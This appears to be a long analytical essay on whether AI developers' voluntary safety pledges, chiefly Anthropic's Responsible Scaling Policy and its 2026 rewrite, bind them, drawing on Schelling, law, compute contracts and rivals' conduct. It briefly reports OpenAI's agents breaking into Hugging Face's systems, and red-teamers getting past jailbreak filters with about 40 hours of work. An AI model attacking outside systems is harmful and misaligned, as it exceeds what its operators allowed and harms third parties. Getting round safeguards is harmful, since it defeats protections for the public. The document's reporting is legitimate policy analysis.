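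Staff could penalize a company for abandoning a pledge. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a developer that dropped the practice would find it harder to hire. But Amodei has a stake in this account, and he gives no figures for how many recruits would have gone elsewhere without the practice.

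The evidence on investors is more discouraging. Anthropic withdrew its rule on stopping in February 2026. In November, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported mounting criticism from AI safety researchers and advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. Anthropic raised $81 billion that same month in the largest initial share sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Some investors may have disliked the withdrawal, but too few stayed away to prevent the sale.

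### Who may rewrite the policy?

Internal rules can make a pledge harder to abandon if the people who want to abandon it need someone else's consent. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it must hear the trust's view but does not need its consent.

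| Decision | Who makes it | What the trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the safety policy | Board | Give its view |
| Approve an ordinary risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receive the report after approval |
| Proceed largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board's approval | Block approval of the risk report |
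| Choose outside reviewers | Anthropic | Block the choice |
| Elect a majority of the board | Trust | Elect and remove these directors |
| Elect the other directors | Stockholders | Nothing |

The trust's strongest power is its power over directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, confirms that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Trustees who objected to an amendment could therefore replace the directors who had approved it and hope that the new directors would reverse it. This would be a drastic response to a change of wording, and trustees with no smaller penalty available might let a series of modest amendments pass. Schelling's donor, who could only end all aid or do nothing, had a similar difficulty.

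Anthropic's seven founders have a separate source of power through a company they own, which holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share doesn't expire, so the trust's influence should grow if the founders leave.

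Stockholders may also be able to change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could do so, and that the required majority would grow over time. A critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, adds that the trustees would not need to consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The trust can still make an amendment awkward, especially if a trustee objects in public, but a rival could not count on it to prevent one.

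Anthropic does not have to tell outsiders before it amends its policy. A notice period could make the pledge more useful to rivals, because it would remove some of the secrecy that makes racing worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If Anthropic had to announce an amendment several months before acting on it, rivals could use that time to prepare, and Anthropic would gain less of a lead by dropping its pledge. But Anthropic would also have to wait before correcting a mistake in the policy, although it could allow changes that made the policy stricter to take effect immediately.

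Some of Anthropic's other rules make a breach more likely to be discovered. Staff can report one anonymously and choose who receives the report. The board hears about these reports every quarter. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. The firm doesn't judge whether the company's decisions were sound, and the Responsible Scaling Officer still interprets unclear wording.

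Anthropic treats its targets for future safety work more loosely. It calls them public goals, "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. It also says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has missed it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that it has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty, which Anthropic completed in October 2026, almost three months early. Because anyone can compare results with the original targets, Anthropic could not quietly replace a missed goal with an easier one.

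The loss from a broken pledge may also be larger if it falls on a specific person. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that developers name the person responsible for every consequential decision and record any objections before acting. They present publishing this information as a first step that one company can take alone. A contract could then give an outsider the power to stop a project, and a law could make the arrangement last. They found that, at most developers, outsiders can currently ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

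### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California has attached a legal penalty to some broken pledges. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its thresholds and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

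The law largely lets the developer decide what to pledge. It doesn't set the thresholds or require anyone to stop at them. A developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so rivals could learn of the change a month after it took effect. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allow similar changes.

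| Rules | What a developer must do when it changes its framework | Largest fine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million for each violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
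| EU AI Act and code of practice | Record what changed and why, and send the update to the EU's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

The American fines are small relative to a leading developer's revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million, the largest SB 53 fine, in just under eight minutes. If a six-week pause reduced its revenue over that time by only 1 per cent, keeping its pledge would cost it about $78 million. A $1 million fine could not outweigh that loss even if the attorney general were certain to impose it. However, a court might find more than one violation, and a public finding would probably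 do more damage than the fine itself.

The European fine is large enough to matter. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. For a company earning $17 billion every quarter, that would be about $2 billion, so even a 4 per cent chance of the full fine would outweigh a gain of $78 million. But the deterrent may be weaker for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because the fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which may be much lower. The deterrent is also limited because the code is voluntary. The fines are for breaking the AI Act, and following the code is one way to show compliance.

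The code also goes further than California's law by committing developers that sign it to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for "acceptable" but must justify them to the AI Office, which can ask for more information. A developer that loosened its criteria just before a release would have to explain the change to the AI Office as well as to the public.

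A developer can also keep its legal duties apart from its more ambitious promises. Anthropic addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate documents and says its Responsible Scaling Policy does not try to cover every legal obligation. The duty to follow a published framework applies most clearly to the document the developer wrote to meet that duty. A false public statement elsewhere about how the developer manages catastrophic risk could still break the law, but openly dropping an ambitious promise is not a false statement.

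The laws may not last in their present form. In October 2026, a federal AI bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing it might have been no better than passing nothing. He also thought that parts of it were stronger than the rival bill Anthropic had modelled it on. Developers that help write the laws can strengthen their own pledges or make them easier to abandon.

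### Contracts that favour speed

Developers have made much firmer commitments to pay for computing power. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year from the end of September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

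These contracts increase *G*, the gain from breaking a pledge to pause. During a pause, Anthropic would lose revenue and still have to pay much of its compute bill, because it cannot return unused chips. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

The contracts also come closer to Schelling's idea of a commitment than a safety pledge does. They specify a sum, and the supplier has both the right and a strong incentive to sue for it. Rivals can read the totals in a public filing. In a game of chicken, where a developer gains by convincing others that it will race, the contracts might persuade a rival to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, they only give the rival another reason to expect a race. Some suppliers might agree to wait for their money. Amazon and Google own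 shares in Anthropic, so they would not want it to fail, but they also profit from selling it more computing power.

Anthropic could afford a short pause in training, although Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this capital "bets on speed" and prevents the companies from slowing down. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale, nearly twice what it owes in the first year. During a pause, the company could also keep selling its existing models and use the idle chips to serve customers or for safety research. A pause of a year or two would be much harder to afford, because the payments grow and customers could move to better models elsewhere.

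A stock market listing adds pressure more through the share price than through votes. Public shareholders have at most 49.9 per cent of the votes on most matters, so they cannot force Anthropic's founders to go faster. But Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At $70, the bottom of the price range proposed for the listing, a 1 per cent fall would cost each of them about $168 million on paper. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, so most of that loss would fall on the causes they choose.

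Promises to investors can create audience costs too. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. An investor who bought shares on that basis would have reason to object to a long pause. The filing also describes slowing down as something the industry would have to do together, so investors have had little warning that Anthropic might do it alone.

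Anthropic's shares rose, Nolan reported, when the company announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. One day's price is weak evidence, because Amodei also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter. But the rise counts against the view that investors punish any restraint.

A stock listing can also make concealment more costly, because American investors can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of Anthropic's filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had determined, based on what it expected from future models,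 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

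## Have the pledges bound the developers that made them?

From the late 1970s, Schelling wrote a series of essays on self-command, by which he meant the ways people bind their later selves. Someone who wants to get up early puts the alarm clock across the room, knowing they will want to turn it off and go back to sleep. One of his more drastic examples was a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. A doctor there could write a letter to the state medical board, confessing to using the drug and asking the board to take away his licence, and leave the letter with the clinic. The clinic tested him at random times and sent the letter to the board if it found cocaine.

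A pledged safety threshold is worth something even if no rival responds to it, as long as it leads the developer to act more safely than it otherwise would have.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, judges Anthropic's pledge largely by this standard. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, began working full-time on Anthropic's in January 2025, and led the rewrite of February 2026. He is also married to Anthropic's president, so he is well informed but not neutral. He writes that he wanted these policies to get companies to build safeguards faster, and that he hoped they would test practices that governments could later require and would spread agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main hopes for them.

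### Where a threshold changed conduct

Karnofsky's best example is resistance to jailbreaks, which trick a model into giving help that its developer has tried to block. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the level 3 safeguards called for them.

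Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. They had a reason to cooperate because the goal was public, the leadership supported it, and an officer was responsible for it. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why its safeguards met the standard. When someone later proposed changing a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

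We can't know what Anthropic would have done without its policy. Anthropic notes that some other companies have built similar filters for biological weapons. The policy may have set an example for them, or Anthropic might have built its filters even without the policy. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the filters deserved so much of the company's effort.

It is also unclear how much protection the filters give. In a reply to Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed that getting round any model's safeguards would take about ten hours' work. He relied partly on a demonstration that turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which the filters did not yet cover. One of the researchers who worked on the demonstration explained that the team had later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that this gap had since been closed.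 The filters probably slow an attacker down and give the company more chances to notice, but a capable team could still have got through.

Karnofsky's verdict on security is mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire and build faster, and to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from duller improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower target, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the new limits on data transfer.

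OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026 is a clearer case of a threshold interrupting development. But the company already had a strong reason to tighten security, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

### Targets that looked out of reach

The level 3 safeguards were difficult but possible to build. Anthropic also promised in 2023 to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, about two months before it activated the level 3 safeguards, because it had found that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The same revision added two higher thresholds, one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

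For the weapons threshold, Anthropic expected to require level 4 standards that it had not yet written. For the research threshold, it required security at least strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it wrote that the safeguards at higher levels "might prove outright impossible" without collective action.

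According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. In support, Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes RAND's highest security standard, level 5, as "currently not possible".

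RAND's remark about level 5 does not show that the minimum security Anthropic had required was out of reach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis from the research institute GovAI, equates that minimum with RAND's level 4, one step lower. Anthropic had warned, however, that the research threshold might need more than the minimum.

A target that nobody expected to hit also did little to motivate people. Karnofsky saw urgency and focus while Anthropic was preparing for level 3. For level 4, the choice seemed to be between trying long shots that would probably waste effort and making gradual improvements while hoping the deadline would not arrive soon. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The 2023 policy had instead based its goals on what would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could do it.

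The distant thresholds also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed one, it would have to pause or slow down alone, which would hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

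The Denver clinic avoided this problem because the doctor did not test his own samples. Anthropic did its own testing, so a heavier penalty for crossing the threshold gave it a stronger reason to find that it had not crossed it. Karnofsky treats this as an argument for a lighter penalty, but it is at least as good an argument for outside testers.

### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 2 of its policy, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it recommended to the whole industry.

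| Situation | Anthropic's duty under version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model can help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Level 3 safeguards | Keep safeguards at least as strong |
| A model can greatly help experts develop new weapons | Level 4 safeguards expected, not yet defined | Apply level 3 safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response |
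| A model can do the work of a junior AI researcher | Level 3 security, and a case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | No separate threshold |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Security against theft by states, at minimum | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests and published risk reports |
| Required safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | No general duty to stop |

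Anthropic kept security against theft by states only as a recommendation to the industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. They describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it might lower if rivals did not match it, and it now starts from a lower standard that it will raise only in certain circumstances, most of which depend on its competitors.

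Anthropic justified this mainly as a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, by contrast, the risk of catastrophe falls when one lab slows down, even though its rivals keep racing. But the three labs in that model are equally careful, whereas Anthropic's argument depends on some developers being less careful than others. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

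Anthropic added in its announcement that the thresholds had not produced the agreement about danger it had hoped for. As with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, quick biology tests had still not established how dangerous its models were. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined the level 4 safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

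Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Karnofsky instead writes that he had pushed for the change since February 2025 mainly to correct design flaws, and that the weak prospects for regulation were already known. He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm governments into acting. He expects that a pause made while the evidence is ambiguous would look like a false alarm and help rivals recruit staff and raise money. He thinks a company leading a race can propose a draw more credibly than one that has dropped out.

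Karnofsky does not accept that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. This alone does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, since a rival in one would also exploit a pause. But each side in a prisoner's dilemma still prefers a mutual pause to a race. Karnofsky may mean that some rivals do not have this preference, in which case there would be nothing to negotiate.

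Karnofsky gives two reasons for changing the old rule before Anthropic actually had to choose between stopping and breaking it. Waiting would have meant that staff had to work towards two incompatible plans, and a last-minute change would have taught other developers that such commitments lapse as soon as they become inconvenient. A decision is usually more trustworthy when it is made before temptation arrives, but Anthropic already faced temptation by February 2026, because it had a very valuable business and expected to reach the thresholds soon.

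In April 2026 Anthropic added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no specific commitment applied, and called the addition a clarification. The company announced a delay in November, nine months after it dropped the rule that could have required one.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy "binds them to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Habryka had been asking about what he regarded as an earlier promise by Anthropic not to advance the state of AI capabilities. By his account, employees disputed that promise but said the scaling policy was an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company. Some also said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models against state-backed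 hackers. He had replied that such protection was unachievable and that the company would change the standard before it had to meet it.

At least one such exchange took place in public. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said that he had been describing what the text required and had not claimed that it would never change. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can cancel the commitment when the time comes.

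These assurances may have influenced what other people did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed in part, writing that much of the original text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far firmer than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement, including his own, and accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he thought the policy's purpose had been to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work.

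Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the rule whatever the consequences. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed with dropping it. Mowshowitz thought it better to abandon a commitment openly and early than to break it quietly later. Both argued that the company should still lose some trust for having made a promise it could not keep.

Karnofsky would rather people judged a change on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a pledge. That is a reasonable way to judge a policy, but it would remove most of the public penalty for weakening a pledge. If outsiders object only to changes they would have disliked anyway, the earlier pledge adds no pressure on the company. Mowshowitz made a similar point when he described public anger at broken commitments as what enforced them.

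### Testing the reply against the texts

Anthropic's defenders correctly answer that the policy allowed revisions from the beginning. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised periodic updates, including "course corrections to existing levels", and specified who had to approve them.

In the same document, Anthropic also wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. It called the level 3 measures "difficult, binding constraints". In its response to the British government, Anthropic described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Someone who read these documents in 2023 could reasonably have expected Anthropic to change the details but keep the commitment to pause.

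Karnofsky goes further, writing that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The 2023 text does not support "always", because its only exception of this kind was for an extreme emergency, and the existence of ordinary competitors with weaker safeguards would not have counted as one. Williams and Freund trace the broader exception to version 2, of October 2024, in which Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

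METR proposed a broad exception before Anthropic published one. In its 2023 introduction to these policies, which Karnofsky quotes, METR suggested that a developer might continue if others' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing this. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic thanked METR (then called ARC Evals) for its advice on the first policy but wrote a much narrower exception.

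Anthropic did not use the exception in version 2 of its policy in 2026 either. The exception depended on what a rival was doing, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not arisen. It changed the rule because it expected that situation to arise. Williams and Freund think this was better than keeping the rule and then invoking the exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

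Anthropic took about a year to change the policy after Karnofsky's first proposals, and he rejects the idea that the company could revise it at any time. Schelling recommended delays of this kind as a method of self-command, because a strong temptation may pass before the waiting period ends. But most of the process was not public. Thomas recalled that staff could read early proposals from January 2025, while outsiders learned of the change when Anthropic published it.

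### How other developers can adjust

Other developers also wrote exceptions into their policies. These exceptions differ in what has to happen before a developer can relax its safeguards and in what it must do afterwards.

| Policy | When the developer may relax | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Others' progress poses an unacceptable risk, and nothing else has worked | Admit that its own work is no longer safe, and press for limits on everyone |
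| Anthropic, September 2023 | Extreme emergency | Consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival is passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |

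OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of those based on ordinary competition. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must remain more protective than the rival in question, but it can lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer with a sufficiently capable model. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. For the release of Astra, it relied on the strength of its own safeguards.

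Google DeepMind's wording was looser. In its February 2025 framework, the company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic drew a similar distinction a year later and was criticized far more for it, probably because it had promised more. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework still allows the company to take other developers' actions into account.

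Schelling advised people who wanted to control themselves to set clear rules and allow no exceptions, because a tempted person can usually find a reason why today is special. A developer that wants to continue will likewise look hard for evidence that its rivals are careless. It can rarely see their safeguards in full, so it will often be able to reach the conclusion it prefers. A pledge with such an exception would bind the developer more tightly if an outside body decided when the exception applied.

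### When a rigid line requires the wrong act

Karnofsky argues more broadly that a commitment helps only if the people who write it foresee the future well enough to choose the right action. Otherwise, it can force a company to work on the wrong safeguard, or to pause when pausing does no good. Staff may also start to follow only the letter of a rule they think is unreasonable, and come to resent safety work in general. He accepts that it could sometimes be right for one company to pause alone, and has written a private document about when. But he does not trust himself to turn it into a rule, because so much depends on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing.

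A simple calculation compares a rigid rule with leaving managers free to choose. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and continuing with a dangerous model does 4. Let *d* be the share of models crossing the line that are dangerous. A rigid rule pauses every model that crosses the line, including the safe ones, so its average harm is 1 − *d*. Managers who are free to choose let the safe models through, but when a model is dangerous, they give in to temptation and continue with probability *t*, so the average harm is 4*dt*.

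If half the models that cross the threshold are dangerous, the rule is better whenever managers would give in more than a quarter of the time. If only a fifth are dangerous, the rule is never better, even if managers always give in. If half are dangerous but rivals carry on regardless, so that a pause prevents only half the harm, the rule is better only when managers would give in more than half the time.

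Karnofsky's case is strongest where *d* is low, because developers set their thresholds early, when they knew little, and where rivals would cancel much of the benefit. The critics think that *t* is close to 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that AI companies break their promises to do something expensive for safety as soon as they have to keep them. The one exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who turned down higher offers in order to join Google, which had promised an ethics board. Karnofsky nearly agrees about how companies behave, since he does not believe that any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy. The calculation also assumes, too generously, that managers can recognise a safe model. In the ambiguous cases that Anthropic describes, they cannot, and they are then likely to decide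 in their own interest.

Schelling allowed that the earlier self may be wrong. In one of his examples, a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during labour, whatever she says at the time, and then begs for it. She was calmer when she made the first request, but by the second she knew what the pain was like. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2026. It had learned a great deal since 2023 about how hard it was to test and protect models, but it also had far more to lose by stopping.

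Outsiders would find a change to a pledge easier to trust if it needed the consent of people who knew what the company had learned but were not tempted to weaken the pledge. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to filling this role, but it cannot block an amendment. METR's Chris Painter worried that without a fixed threshold, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

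Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Rules like these are unlikely to require the wrong action, because they would make sense in almost any future. Outsiders could also check some of them without measuring how dangerous a model is. But a developer with a well-staffed safety team and a careful board could still release a dangerous model.

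## Have rivals slowed down when one developer did?

A pledge that restrains only the company that made it leaves rivals' models as dangerous as they were. A pledge can do more if rivals follow the example, perhaps by publishing a similar document, adopting a particular safeguard or slowing their own development. Writing a document takes a few months of staff time. A safeguard uses computing power and annoys some customers, and a company that slows down may fall behind its competitors. Rivals should therefore be most likely to publish a document and least likely to slow down.

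### How the documents spread

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies adopted the same if-then plan as Anthropic.

Some of this was probably imitation, but the companies were also under the same outside influences. METR was promoting the idea to several developers at once. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. By late October, OpenAI had announced that it was writing its own policy. It might well have written one that year even if Anthropic had not.

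A deadline did more to prompt the later documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did not follow Anthropic's example for more than 16 months, then all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. The Paris summit, which was the deadline under the Seoul commitments, explains that timing better than imitation does. All 12 developers on METR's list had signed those commitments, but eight other signatories, including IBM, Mistral and Samsung, are not on the list. Nobody could penalise them for missing the deadline. California and the European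 Union now legally require some of this documentation, so a new framework reveals little about whether its developer is imitating Anthropic.

As safety thresholds spread among developers, so did exceptions to them. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published wording that let them take account of rivals with weaker safeguards. This is consistent with developers reading each other's policies closely. Once one company makes its pledge conditional, a rival with an unconditional pledge is more exposed to competition and can cite that company's exception when writing its own.

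### The race to the top

Amodei's theory of how one company can improve the others is the "race to the top". In his November essay, he described three ways it works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, they may match its practices to compete for staff, and the public can oversee the industry better if it has detailed analyses of the risks. He stressed that the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

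He describes recruitment in the most detail. He says new recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts that candidates' stated reasons are reliable. Candidates know that Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, so they may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The companies they turned down would then overestimate how much the practice mattered. Even accurate feedback mostly encourages practices that would hurt a rival less than losing good researchers. That might be enough to get a rival to hire an evaluator or publish a report, but a six-week delay is a much larger sacrifice.

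The best recent example of one company copying another is the use of outside evaluators. OpenAI named its first evaluators two months after Anthropic committed to using them, though it gave them less access. The White House was also pressing companies toward outside evaluation, so Anthropic's commitment may not have been the only cause.

A race to the top works best for the leading company, because others have more reason to copy it, but Amodei admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the added speed, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still push others to improve their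 safety practices, though less strongly.

Google's behaviour in 2026 supports the objection. TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's latest updates had left Google behind. Google responded by concentrating its AI leadership in California to speed up work on Gemini, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman, a strategic role, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over with an emphasis on quick results. Google's AI spending plans for the year had reached as much as $205 billion. Anthropic's lead was only partly responsible for these changes, since Google also faced delays and staff departures.

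### Did rivals hold back their own hacking models?

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it thought the model was too good at hacking for general release. Those organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Because the restriction was costly and easy for rivals to see, it is a useful test of whether they copy such safeguards.

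A week after Anthropic announced its restriction, OpenAI limited access to a hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security workers, but the two decisions were only partly alike. OpenAI's model was a more permissive version of one the public could already use, so the company was widening access for some people rather than withholding a new model from everyone else. It had also started vetting such users in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement.

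Anthropic kept comparable models from the public only briefly. In June it released one, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI similarly released Astra with new safeguards. By 11 September, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

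Both companies ended up selling very capable models behind filters, which is some evidence that a safeguard can become normal across the industry. But it is poor evidence that one company's refusal to sell leads others to refuse, because the company that refused changed its mind within about two months.

### Calls to slow down

Employees called for a slower pace before their chief executives did. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a public call for one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the same month, and OpenAI slowed some of its work during the summer.

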